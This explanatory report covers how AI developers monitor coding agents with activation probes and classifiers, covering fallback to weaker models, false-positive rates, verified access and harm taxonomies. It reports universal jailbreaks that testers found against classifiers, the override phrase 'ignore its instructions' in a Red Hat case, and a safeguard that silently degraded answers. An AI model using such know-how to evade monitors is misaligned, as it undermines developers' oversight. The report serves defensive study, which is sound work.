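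Anthropic tested this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 in a "shadow deployment", which normally means that a system scores live traffic without acting on it. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of the traffic. The table gives Cunningham and colleagues' results for each generation of the design.

| System | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on real traffic |
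|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The large fall in compute is easy to believe, but the other two columns need more care. The paper compares the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, although Anthropic's more recent version of the old design had already reached 0.073%. The final system also refused slightly more than the two before it, and the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did.

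The robustness comparison rests on very few vulnerabilities. If the final system were no better than the separate classifiers, testers would find between three and four vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts on average. Assuming the attempts were independent, they would still find one or none by luck about one time in nine. But the three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in about a million attempts. At the old rate, they would have had about 19, and luck is unlikely to explain that gap. Judging the exchange as a whole does seem to have helped, although Anthropic also changed the questions and the prizes between rounds.

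The prize programme also didn't attract every capable attacker. Experts working outside it used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade.

### Long prompts at Google DeepMind

Anthropic cut the exchanges in its probe comparisons to at most 20,000 tokens. An agent working on a large codebase can read far more than that, and length is a serious problem for simple probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The simplest probe calculated *z* for every token from one layer in the middle of the model and averaged it over the whole prompt.

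Averaging token scores works if the prompt is short. If a request has ten incriminating tokens at a *z* of 10 and ten neutral ones at −1, the average is 4.5, and the probe flags it. If the same ten incriminating tokens appear with 990 neutral ones, the average falls to about −0.9, which looks safe. In Google's tests, this probe missed about 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones, which the researchers made by adding a harmful request to large amounts of ordinary code.

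Using the highest score instead of the average creates the opposite problem, because a long text has many more tokens that could trigger the probe. One probe of this type caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. For further experiments, Google chose a probe that calculates a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest one. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts, although it was trained only on short text. Google also trained a different probe on long text, which worked about as well overall but cost 22 times as much to train.

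Google's test is probably the most relevant experiment on activation classifiers for coding agents so far, because an agent's prompt often looks like the test prompts, with one short request and a great deal of code. However, the prompts were synthetic, and the probe still missed 26% of conversations that turned malicious over several messages and 42% of requests that another model had disguised as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model used as a classifier, missed about 14% and 21%, respectively.

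Google therefore also combined them, in a slightly different cascade from Anthropic's. The probe passes prompts that score below one threshold, flags those above a higher one, and sends only the uncertain ones in between to the language model. With about 8% of prompts going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either part alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Kramár and colleagues say the work informed the cyber misuse probes that Google has since put into Gemini products. They studied only prompts, so their results don't cover a model that starts on a harmless task and moves into an attack halfway through.

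### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI added activation classifiers in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), they run on the two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, and OpenAI trains and tunes them separately for each because activation patterns differ. OpenAI doesn't publish a formula, so it isn't clear whether the classifiers are linear.

OpenAI uses these classifiers to decide when to pause a response. If the activations suggest the model is about to write something harmful, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. If the check confirms the problem, the system blocks the answer. Otherwise, the text continues after a short delay. As with the first stage of Anthropic's cascade, the activation classifier can presumably be more sensitive than it could be if every alarm ended the conversation.

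Pausing the output for a check may be more useful in an agent than in a chat. A reader may already be able to use half a paragraph of dangerous advice, but a harness can't run a command until the model has finished writing it. If the check covers tool calls as well as answers, it can stop the action before it happens.

Activation classifiers also help with the first step of the two-step monitor that OpenAI later used for GPT-6 Astra. On Sol and Terra, they work alongside an updated version of the older topic classifiers, and a flag from any of them sends the content to the slower reasoning model. On a test set of difficult cases, the whole system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology activity and 80.6% of the high-risk cybersecurity activity. These catch rates are hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate from the same test, because a classifier that flags everything would catch 100% of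 the high-risk activity.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing before the launch, often within hours. Some of them let the model carry out long agent tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The testers had much better access than a real attacker, including live feedback on the classifiers' labels and the slower monitor's reasoning. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks they reported, but the Institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

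### Text the user never typed

All of these designs needed a definition of input, which in a chat was mostly the user's message. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for its Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models, says that the classifiers run on every user request and also review everything the model reads. That includes search results, files, Claude's memory of earlier conversations, and material from connectors, which link Claude to outside services such as an email account. The page warns users that content they "didn't type" can trigger a classifier.

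Anthropic describes this as working the same way in the chat window as in Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the version for Microsoft 365. But the effect is much greater in an agent, which may read hundreds of pages to carry out a one-sentence request. For example, if a hospital pharmacist asks Cowork to tidy a folder that contains a toxicology paper, the biology classifier for Opus 5.5 could flag the paper, although the request was about filing.

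The classifiers cover only a few subjects, which limits the disruption they cause. On Opus 5.5 these are cybersecurity, biology, the development of advanced language models, and attempts to extract Claude's internal reasoning. People whose ordinary files deal with software flaws or viruses are most likely to notice the disruption.

There are still good reasons for classifiers to check more than the typed conversation. A user can put a harmful request in a document as easily as in a message, and a check on typed text alone would miss it. In the 2025 espionage campaign, a classifier reading tool results would have had far more to examine than an output filter, though it might still have passed each small task as legitimate.

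The same content can also trigger a classifier more than once. Anthropic tells users who switch back to the stronger model after a flag that the classifier may react again if the original request is still in the conversation. An agent's history goes back to the model with every tool call, so a problematic file from the first minute could keep triggering the classifier until the user removes it or starts a new session. How the product handles unfinished work after a flag is a separate design decision.

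Wider reading also takes a lot of compute for a separate classifier, which has to process every file the agent opens. A probe adds almost no compute, because the main model has to process the file anyway. Anthropic's help page doesn't describe how the classifiers for Opus 5 and 5.5 work, but probes make this kind of coverage much more practical.

Probes may also detect risks that a text classifier doesn't report. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, compared pairs of agent sessions with identical messages and actions, where only the tool's description determined whether using it was safe. Three guard models' verdicts distinguished the safe sessions from the unsafe ones no better than chance, but a simple linear readout of the same models' activations ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly. The activation pattern for unsafe tool use was almost unrelated to the one for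 harmful content, so a probe trained on harmful chats would probably miss it. Developers would need labelled examples of agents at work, many of them involving mistakes by agents rather than deliberate harm by users.

### Where the line goes

The basic method has hardly changed since Llama Guard. Developers collect examples, label them as allowed or not, train a classifier to score new ones, and choose the score above which the product acts. Activation classifiers take the model's activations as input rather than text, but they learn from the same kind of labels. Anthropic trained its probe partly on the scores of an earlier text classifier.

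Setting the threshold means deciding which mistakes to accept. Sharma and colleagues looked for the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false alarms under fixed limits, such as 5% on single-message chats. Kramár and colleagues gave each type of error a weight. Flagging an ordinary prompt counted ten times as much as missing an attack, because attacks are very rare. Flagging a harmless prompt that looked like an attack counted less than half as much as missing a real one, so Google was fairly willing to flag security professionals' legitimate work.

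A company can change what a classifier blocks after releasing a product. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions, including many that were very likely harmless. It calls these probably harmless requests a safety margin. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the margin using the method from the 2025 paper. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts on the changes, generated new training data from the constitution and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, biology questions then triggered the classifier about 85% less often.

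Anthropic still calibrates some of these thresholds on chat. Cunningham and colleagues adjusted their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. An agent routinely handles log files, source code and other people's emails, and a threshold that suits WildChat may be too strict or too lenient for those. The 0.05% refusal rate on real traffic is also measured per query, while one agent session can involve hundreds of requests.

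Unlike Llama Guard, which a company could download and put in front of any model, an activation classifier works only with the model whose activations it was trained on. Each new model therefore needs a new classifier, and the company that runs the model has to supply it. Businesses that build agents on someone else's model through an API normally can't see its activations, so they depend on the provider for this kind of check.

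Like Astra's refusals, classifiers have begun to depend on the user's account. Anthropic is adding signals about how much it trusts an account to its safeguards for Opus 5 and 5.5, and OpenAI gives Astra's monitors more context on users it considers high risk.

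## What happens when a classifier flags an agent's work?

In a chatbot, a flag usually led to a refusal, and the user lost one answer. For developers building on Anthropic's models in 2025, a classifier that fired partway through a response ended it, and Anthropic's sample code then reset the conversation. A reset does more damage to an agent, because the conversation contains all its progress, including which files it has read and which fixes it has tried.

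In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began using less drastic responses. One is fallback, which sends the flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, requests to its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex that looked like risky cybersecurity work went to the older GPT-5.2 early in the year. Anthropic made fallback the default in its apps when it released Claude Fable 5 in June. A flag can also pause the agent until its user decides what to do, and in some cases it still leads to an outright block.

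### Fallback in Anthropic's apps

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, running on Fable 5, to find out why a login page rejects valid passwords. While looking, the agent opens a folder that contains attack code from an old security test. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains what happens next.

The classifiers check everything the model reads, so the old attack code can cause a flag even though the developer never mentioned it. If the cybersecurity classifier flags a request, Claude Code reruns it on Opus 4.8 in the same conversation. For a biology flag, it uses Opus 5 instead. The developer sees a notice about the switch and a label showing which model answered. Opus then handles the rest of the conversation unless the developer picks Fable 5 again from the menu.

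Switching back may not work for long, because the attack code is still in the conversation and can trigger a second fallback. Anthropic suggests editing the previous message before retrying, but that helps only if the problem is in something the user typed, and here it is in a file the agent opened.

Opus 4.8 has its own classifiers. If they also block the request, the developer can only reword it or apply for verified access. When a request tries to extract the model's internal reasoning, which a competitor could use to train its own model, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 block it without sending it to a second model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, questions like "why did you do that?" don't trigger this block.

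If a user has turned off automatic switching, a flag pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to a weaker model. Anthropic doesn't let users approve a flagged request and continue on Fable 5. That option wouldn't help against misuse, because the person approving the request would be the one whose request looked suspicious.

### Fallback through the API

A company that builds its own agent on Anthropic's API gets a refusal unless it sets up fallback. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes the refusal as an ordinary successful response with a marker showing why the model stopped, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". Heloir Yan points out in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the developer's code has to catch the refusal. Software that checks only for errors could treat an empty answer as finished work.

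Developers can let Anthropic choose the fallback model or name up to three models themselves, and they have to include the setting in every request. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that software often has separate code for retries and for continuing after a tool call, and any of it may leave the setting out. An agent sends a new request after every tool call, so leaving the setting out of that code could leave most of the agent's work without a fallback.

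After a fallback, the API sends later requests in that conversation straight to the second model for about an hour, so the developer doesn't keep paying for attempts that would probably fail. If several agents share a job, only the one that received the refusal switches. A security audit by five agents could therefore combine work from two models of different ability, and its author would need to check the usage records to know which model did what.

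A flag can also arrive while the model is writing. If the API is streaming the response, sending text as the model produces it, the second model continues from the unfinished text. It doesn't receive an unfinished tool call, so a partial command never runs. But a flag doesn't undo commands that ran earlier in the session. If the agent has already moved half of a customer database to a new server, the second model has to continue from there. After an outright block, no model continues the work.

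Anthropic has also changed which blocked requests it charges for. In June it didn't bill developers when a classifier blocked a request before the model had written anything. By September it billed for these blocks in biology, the development of advanced language models, and the extraction of reasoning, so that people testing the classifiers in bulk would have to pay. Anthropic says these are the categories where it measures few false positives. It still doesn't charge for such blocks in cybersecurity, which suggests that false positives are more common there.

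### Delays, pauses and suspensions at OpenAI

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI made fallback to a less capable model optional. When a request needed an extra safety check, Codex told the user that the answer would take longer and could offer to retry on Luna, a faster but less capable model. OpenAI said this control would not switch models without telling the user. If the user waited, the check either let the answer continue or blocked it. OpenAI's help page, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, was later revised and now mentions the wait and the possible block but not the faster model.

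If an account made many risky-looking requests, all its requests could temporarily get the extra check. Someone who had spent the morning testing a company's defences in Codex might then wait longer for help with a spreadsheet. OpenAI planned to share these account-level checks between Codex and ChatGPT, so activity in one could slow down the other.

If suspicious cybersecurity activity through the API exceeds certain thresholds, OpenAI can go beyond withholding an answer and temporarily revoke access to the model. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* mentions a seven-day period and an appeal through customer support. Unless the business attaches an identifier to each end user, the whole organisation may lose access, so one customer's behaviour could shut down an agent that thousands of others use.

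Pauses that wait for the user's approval come mainly from OpenAI's misalignment monitor for GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, the monitor can pause the work again after the user lets the agent continue. On mobile, and for customers whose data OpenAI doesn't retain, the conversation may end for good, as it does in the API. Asking the user makes sense here because the monitor looks for agents that have misunderstood their instructions, and the user knows what the instructions meant.

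### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to block more than their designers consider harmful, which makes these interruptions more common. If the boundary for blocking cybersecurity requests lay exactly where harm begins, a slight misjudgment would let a harmful request through. Anthropic therefore also blocks some requests that fall short of real concern, and these form the safety margin. Anthropic says a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get past.

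The margin also limits the harm from some jailbreaks, because a trick that gets a request just over the boundary may only unlock something in the margin, which was probably harmless. Anthropic says the bypass that Amazon reported in June was of this kind.

For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier release. It considers the underlying model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. More precise classifiers would have taken time to develop, and Anthropic estimates that waiting for the biology ones would have delayed general release by weeks or months. It chose a broad block so that everyone else could use the model in the meantime. In effect, biologists and security staff had more of their work blocked for the sake of an early release that mostly benefited other people.

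The margin covers some routine security work. Anthropic says its classifiers still block a large fraction of low-risk activities such as scanning publicly accessible systems. The company doesn't intend to block debugging, log analysis or installing security patches, but these can also fall within the margin.

Fallback makes a large margin easier to accept. When a chatbot wrongly refused, the user got nothing, whereas a wrongly flagged Fable 5 user usually gets an answer from Opus. A false alarm then leaves the user with a weaker model, which may matter little for a simple question and a lot for a week of difficult programming. Malicious users also get an answer from Opus if its own safeguards allow it, so fallback mainly denies them the stronger model's extra ability.

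### What the blocks cost users

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, it said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Complaints began almost immediately. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" led to a downgrade to the weaker model, although the same question soon worked normally. ilSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz said standard cancer terminology had set off the safeguards.

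People objected most to a safeguard they couldn't see. Fable 5 limited its help with building other advanced AI models by giving worse answers, without notifying users or switching to another model. A researcher whose agent wrote poor training code couldn't tell whether the safeguard was the cause. Anthropic soon agreed to make the intervention visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), adding that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

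*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* collects results from several independent evaluators who measured the effect before Anthropic suspended the model on 12 June. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly on science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test made up of long agent tasks, evaluators reported that the model refused about 35% of them. Both sets of tasks are harder and more scientific than most people's work, so neither figure is an estimate for ordinary use. But they show that the rate for some kinds of work can be much higher than the average of under 5%.

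Vals AI, another testing organisation, scored Fable 5 with fallback and then again with every refusal counted as a failure. The overall score fell only from 75.1% to 74.9%, but the score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.2% to 55.6%. The gap between the science scores roughly measures how much fallback helps, since Opus 4.8 answered most of the questions that Fable 5 wasn't allowed to.

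Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an additional classifier. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more often. *False Positives*, an article from the IT news site it-daily, describes developers' complaints that month. In one case, a request to scan source code for unused lines triggered a switch to Opus. Programmers working in C, C++ and Rust seemed to have the most trouble. Words such as "hook" and "unsafe" could set off the classifier, though "unsafe" is an ordinary Rust keyword that marks code the compiler can't fully check. These are individual reports, and there is no count of how many projects were affected.

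Anthropic says its August update to the biology classifier reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%, but it didn't publish the number of sessions or questions behind that figure. Fable 5 became more useful for interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms and helping doctors with clinical tasks.

Professional biologists gained much less. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional research or drug development. It gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A classifier can't easily tell such work from an attempt to make a poison.

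Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no catch rate from before or after the change. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much protection, if any, was lost in making the product more convenient for users. If the catch rate held up, most of the biology questions blocked at launch had been blocked for very little benefit.

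### The arithmetic of long sessions

A rate that sounds negligible for one request can matter in a session with hundreds of them. In Anthropic's test of its probe-based classifier on real traffic, the system would have refused 0.05% of requests. For a rough calculation, suppose all of those were false alarms and an agent's harmless session involves 200 checks. Each check has a 99.95% chance of passing. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one check raises a false alarm is:

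1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

At the rate in Anthropic's test, one false alarm per 2,000 checks, about 9.5% of harmless sessions with 200 checks would include a false alarm. The share is about 1% for sessions with 20 checks and 39% for sessions with 1,000. To keep it at 1% for a session of 200 checks, the classifier could make only about one false alarm per 20,000 checks, a tenth of the rate in the test. Fable 5's larger margin presumably produces more false alarms than the test did.

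The errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because successive checks in an agent session read much of the same text. A file that passes or triggers a flag once will probably do so again. In the extreme case, where all 200 checks always give the same result, only 0.05% of sessions would have a false alarm. Correlation doesn't change the average of 0.1 false alarms per session, but it concentrates them in fewer sessions and on fewer people.

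For example, suppose one session in 100 involves security-related code that triggers a false alarm on 5% of checks, and the other 99 never trigger any. The overall rate is still 0.05% per check, but the false alarms now fall in only about 1% of sessions. Nearly every session with security-related code has at least one, and these sessions average ten each. Most users would never notice the classifier, but a programmer who maintains a password library could hardly use the model. The complaints from people working in Rust and C fit this pattern better than they fit independent errors.

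Fallback makes a mistaken flag more disruptive because it affects every later request. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model unless the user switches back. If errors are independent and users don't switch back, a 0.05% error rate per check would put nearly 5% of requests on the weaker model, on average, in sessions of 200 requests.

Session averages can also mislead. Anthropic hasn't published fallback rates by session length, but if, for example, 90% of sessions were short chats with a 1% chance of fallback and the rest were long agent jobs with a 40% chance, the overall average would be 4.9%. Anthropic could then truthfully say "less than 5%" even though two in five long jobs lost the stronger model. OpenAI warns that its safeguards for Astra may mistakenly interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks.

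### Verified access

A more accurate classifier can't solve the whole problem, because a security tester and an attacker can send the same request. They differ in who they are and whether the target's owner has given permission. A claim typed into the conversation proves neither, and the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign posed as security firm employees. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore set up programmes that check customers' identity or organisation and then relax some blocks for them.

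Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is for people whose legitimate defensive work the safeguards interrupt. Organisations that already used Opus 4.8 through the programme can use Opus 5 with fewer cybersecurity restrictions, but Opus 5.5 isn't included. Under the Life Sciences Verification Program, approved organisations can use Claude models, including Mythos, for internal research and development with safeguards that permit more biology work.

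OpenAI started its version, Trusted Access for Cyber, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity online, and companies could request access for a whole team. In August 2026 OpenAI expanded Daybreak, its programme for cybersecurity defenders, and released GPT-5.6-Cyber to vetted users. Many defenders had faced high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* reported that OpenAI said it had trained the new model to refuse fewer of the riskier dual-use requests. This training goes further than switching off a classifier because it changes how the model itself behaves.

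OpenAI's Daybreak Blue approval covers only a particular person or service, project, model and product, and access to specialist models through Daybreak Red requires separate approval. In managed workspaces, companies can't extend their trusted access to customers. These limits make it harder for other people to get access through one approved account, but they also leave a small software firm's customers facing the ordinary blocks, even when their work is legitimate.

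Identity checks also don't show what an agent does after its user gets access. An approved tester's agent might move from the client's server to one that belongs to a neighbouring business. OpenAI therefore tells developers with approved access to check that each sensitive tool call is within the agreed scope before running it, and to stop the agent if no reviewer is available. Developers have to build that check themselves.

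## Do harm categories written for chat fit what agents do?

A classifier flags only what its developers have trained or told it to look for. Most guard models that a company can download or rent come with a list of things a chatbot shouldn't write. Agents write things too, so these lists still have some use, but they leave out much of what a malicious user might want an agent to do.

### The lists from the chatbot years

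OpenAI's free Moderation check had eleven categories when Inan and colleagues compared it with Llama Guard in 2023, and it now has thirteen. They cover hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content, violence and illicit advice, with narrower versions for cases such as threats or sexual content about minors. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) defines each category by what a text or image contains. The illicit category, for example, covers advice on how to commit illicit acts, and OpenAI's example is the phrase "how to shoplift". Abuse aimed at an ethnic group counts as hate, while abuse aimed at chess players counts as harassment.

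OpenAI also offers these categories as a check in its Guardrails library. According to OpenAI's *Moderation* page, developers can choose which categories to use, and all thirteen apply by default. If a developer adds the default check to an agent that pays invoices, it covers graphic violence but not the payment of a false invoice.

*AILuminate* (2025) sets out twelve hazard categories that MLCommons, a non-profit, intended for the whole industry to share. They include violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons, defamation, privacy and specialized advice. MLCommons uses them to test chatbots with one prompt and one response at a time. In most categories, a response may describe a crime but must not enable, encourage or endorse it. Sexual content and specialized advice count as hazards only in some settings, so developers can leave those two out. MLCommons says that the taxonomy applies to hazardous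 content and that it didn't develop the list to assess the risk of actual harm.

The original Llama Guard had six categories, mostly defined as kinds of statement, such as those that could help people plan violence. For Llama Guard 3, Meta switched to thirteen hazards from an earlier MLCommons list and added a fourteenth category. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* calls it Code Interpreter Abuse, after the tool that lets a model run the code it writes. It covers attempts to overload a system, break out of the isolated container in which the code runs, or gain more rights on the machine than the user should have. Llama Guard 4 kept the category, which NVIDIA, a host of the model, describes as being for "text-only tool-call use cases".

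Code Interpreter Abuse was the only category Meta added for tools, and it proved harder to apply than the others. For training data, Meta had one language model write safe and unsafe requests and another, without safety training, write the code. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* reports that Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 12.5% of the harmless examples in its code interpreter test and 17.4% in its search tool test, compared with 4% for ordinary English responses. Earlier results on the code interpreter test were much worse. Llama Guard 2 flagged 67% of the harmless examples, and GPT-4, working from the MLCommons categories, flagged 90%. Meta deliberately trained on harmless examples that were hard to tell from unsafe ones. If the test also contained many of these, everyday code would cause fewer false alarms than these figures suggest.

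### Commands have no topic

Harm categories written for chat sort text by topic, which works well when the harm comes from what someone reads. It works badly for `rm -rf /`, a command that tells many computers to delete all their files. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) points out that Llama Guard's verdict on the command will depend on the surrounding text, although the important fact is that nobody can undo the deletion. If that text mentions revenge, Llama Guard might classify the command as vandalism or a cybercrime. Without that clue, none of Llama Guard's fourteen categories clearly applies.

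Yang instead sorts actions by what they do. AgentTrust, an open-source tool, intercepts each action an agent proposes and records its type, such as deleting a file, running a shell command or reading a password. It then applies 170 written rules to allow the action, warn about it, block it or send it for review. Its benchmark covers six groups of risks: file operations, network access, code execution, credential exposure, data exfiltration (copying data out of a system) and system configuration. The rules gave the expected verdict in 95% of 300 scenarios, though Yang created both the rules and the scenarios.

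Sorting by type of action helps with deletion because the type shows that the action may be permanent. But Yang designed the tool mainly for accidents, in which an agent does something its user never wanted. For misuse, a rule must also account for whether the user has the right to delete the files, and the command doesn't include that information.

This problem is worse in penetration testing. Testing a server is a crime unless its owner agreed to the test, and the agreement is usually in a contract that the agent never receives.

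### Red Hat's laptop agent

A team at Red Hat ran into these limits while building an agent that helps employees replace their laptops. The agent is an example for customers to install and adapt, so Linoy Bitan's account for Red Hat (2026) covers building and testing it rather than long-term use by real staff. The team checked the agent's input first with PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta that looks for attempts to override the agent's instructions, and then with Llama Guard 3, which looks for harmful content. The published configuration has no check on the agent's output.

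Llama Guard blocked much of the work the agent was there to do. Looking up an employee raised a privacy flag, and ordinary IT recommendations were flagged as specialized advice. Common confirmation words triggered the self-harm category, and normal use of the agent's tools triggered Code Interpreter Abuse. The team configured the agent to ignore flags in these four categories and keep blocking on the rest.

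The MLCommons standard treats two categories as dependent on the setting, and only one of them, specialized advice, was among the four the team switched off. The team also switched off the only category written with tools in mind. Llama Guard still checked every message for the remaining ten, including defamation, false election information and weapons of mass destruction, which rarely come up when people ask for a new laptop.

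The team worried that an employee would tell the agent to ignore its instructions and open 100 tickets in ServiceNow, the company's helpdesk system. Opening one ticket is the agent's job, and none of Llama Guard's categories covers opening too many. PromptGuard could catch the phrase about ignoring instructions, and the team had reason to want it, because a medium-sized model without it obeyed such orders in early tests. But an employee could also ask for 100 tickets without using that phrase. A limit on tickets per person would probably prevent that better than either classifier.

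PromptGuard also flagged text that users hadn't written. In one version of the agent, the software splits the job into 19 steps and writes a short prompt for each. One of these prompts tells the model to judge from a summary whether the employee is eligible for a laptop, and to respond with only one word. PromptGuard read these internal prompts instead of what the employee had typed, and rated one of them unsafe with a confidence of 0.9965. An employee who typed "refresh laptop", a request the agent had invited, got the reply "I can't answer that."

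The team believes its own prompts looked like injection attempts. That is plausible because a detector built for chat is trained to flag text that gives a model instructions, and an agent's software sends such text at every step. The team could send only the employee's words to PromptGuard, but many companies run such checks in a gateway between the application and the model, where the user's words are already part of a longer prompt. When Bitan wrote, the team hadn't yet fixed the problem. It considered a fix less urgent because each step in this version has so little freedom that the 100-ticket trick would be hard to carry out.

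### Anthropic's four kinds of cybersecurity work

Llama Guard 3 mentions hacking as one example under non-violent crimes. For Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic has replaced that sort of entry with 35 entries. It sorts them into four categories, mostly by who gains from an activity and how much harm it could do.

| Category | Two examples | Anthropic's reasoning | Intended treatment |
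|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; hiding malicious software from antivirus tools | Attackers gain far more than defenders | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; writing code that exploits a flaw | Security professionals do this work, but it imitates an attack | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find | The work tends towards defence | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a margin |
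| Benign use | Fixing a known flaw; taking malware apart to study it | Little or no chance of abuse | Allow |

Anthropic prohibits using its model to evade detection or move data out of a network, although it acknowledges that defenders regularly practise both to see whether anyone notices. It does so because the potential harm is high and real attackers often use these techniques, and it accepts that some defenders will lose a legitimate use of the model.

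A request's purpose sometimes decides its category. Debugging malware is prohibited and reverse-engineering it is benign, although both may begin with the same file and the same question about what the code does. The text of the requests can help distinguish them, because someone who wants the malware to work will usually have to ask for a fix.

The line between allowed and blocked vulnerability searches depends on what other models can do. Anthropic argues that defenders gain more than attackers when people find and report flaws, and it cites the US government's similar view on disclosure. If widely available models can already find a flaw, blocking Fable 5 from finding it protects nobody and delays the repair. Anthropic wants to block searches for very complex flaws that normally only top experts can identify. It also blocks automated exploit writing, since attackers can build exploits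 from a public report or a security patch.

A request can move from one category to another even if its wording stays the same. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell at that time, when no other tool could, would rate as severe. The same jailbreak would add nothing today, because every scanner detects the flaw. A classifier therefore needs regular updates about the rest of the industry, which it can't get from the conversation.

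The list alone isn't enough to classify high-risk dual-use requests, because whether they are misuse depends on who is doing the work and under what authorization. The more detailed list does show which requests need verified access, which the single word "hacking" didn't.

### Lists built for agents

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks, has written several guides for AI systems, including a top ten for agentic applications. The guides are for people who secure whole systems, so they cover risks that nobody would look for in a single text, such as failures that spread between agents, poor audit records or a compromised supplier.

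The SingGuard Team (2026) at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, built a risk taxonomy for guard models in *SingGuard-NSFA* (short for "Not-Secure-For-Agents") and compared it with three OWASP guides. The taxonomy covers 8 of the 10 risks in OWASP's list for language model applications, but only 6 of 10 in its list for agentic applications and 8 of 17 in its longer guide to agent threats. The missing risks mostly concern several agents working together or the design of the system around them. The team left them out because it included only risks that a guard can detect in a single message or response.

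The taxonomy starts from three properties that security engineers protect. Confidentiality means information reaches only the people entitled to it, integrity means nobody changes data or systems without permission, and availability means the system keeps working. Under these properties, the SingGuard Team defined seven domains with 185 variants of risk, 160 for what users ask and 25 for what the agent answers. Stealing personal data or an agent's system prompt threatens confidentiality, malware requests and destructive commands threaten integrity, and a request designed to make the agent run without end threatens availability. Prompt injection and jailbreaking have their own domain, which spans all three properties because attackers can use these techniques against any of them.

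Ant Group's taxonomy leaves out pornography, violence and drugs because the team treats them as problems with what a model says. It would therefore cover a request for an agent to wipe a company's servers, but probably not a request to send threats to a former partner every morning, even though sending them is also an action. An agent that serves the public would need a chat-era list as well.

On the team's own tests, its guard models all reached an F1 score of at least 94%. F1 combines the share of risky texts a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The team generated both the training data and these tests from the same 185 definitions, although it used different instructions for each and removed near-duplicates. A fairer test used 562 examples from five public collections of agent attacks and their translations, and the largest model scored 91.3%. The team kept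 only examples whose risk showed in one query, so the result is weak evidence of whether the models can tell an authorized test from an unauthorized one that looks identical.

A further experiment suggests that the chat-era list partly limited older guard models. The SingGuard Team left Llama Guard 3 unchanged and trained small classifiers for the new domains on its internal activations. Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA* reports that this raised the F1 score by 17.6 points on the main test of user requests, with smaller gains on the other tests. The model evidently already held some of the information needed to recognise agent threats, but its classification into fourteen categories did not use it.

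MLCommons is also planning a separate scheme for agents, the MLCommons Agentic Product Maturity Ladder, with different principles for each stage of a product's development. MLCommons says that existing agent benchmarks can't inform real deployment decisions. The ladder's release candidate (MLCommons, 2026) separates agents that work under ordinary conditions from those that have also shown they can resist attackers. The ladder rates whole products, so it wouldn't define what a classifier should block.

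### Guard models that read a policy

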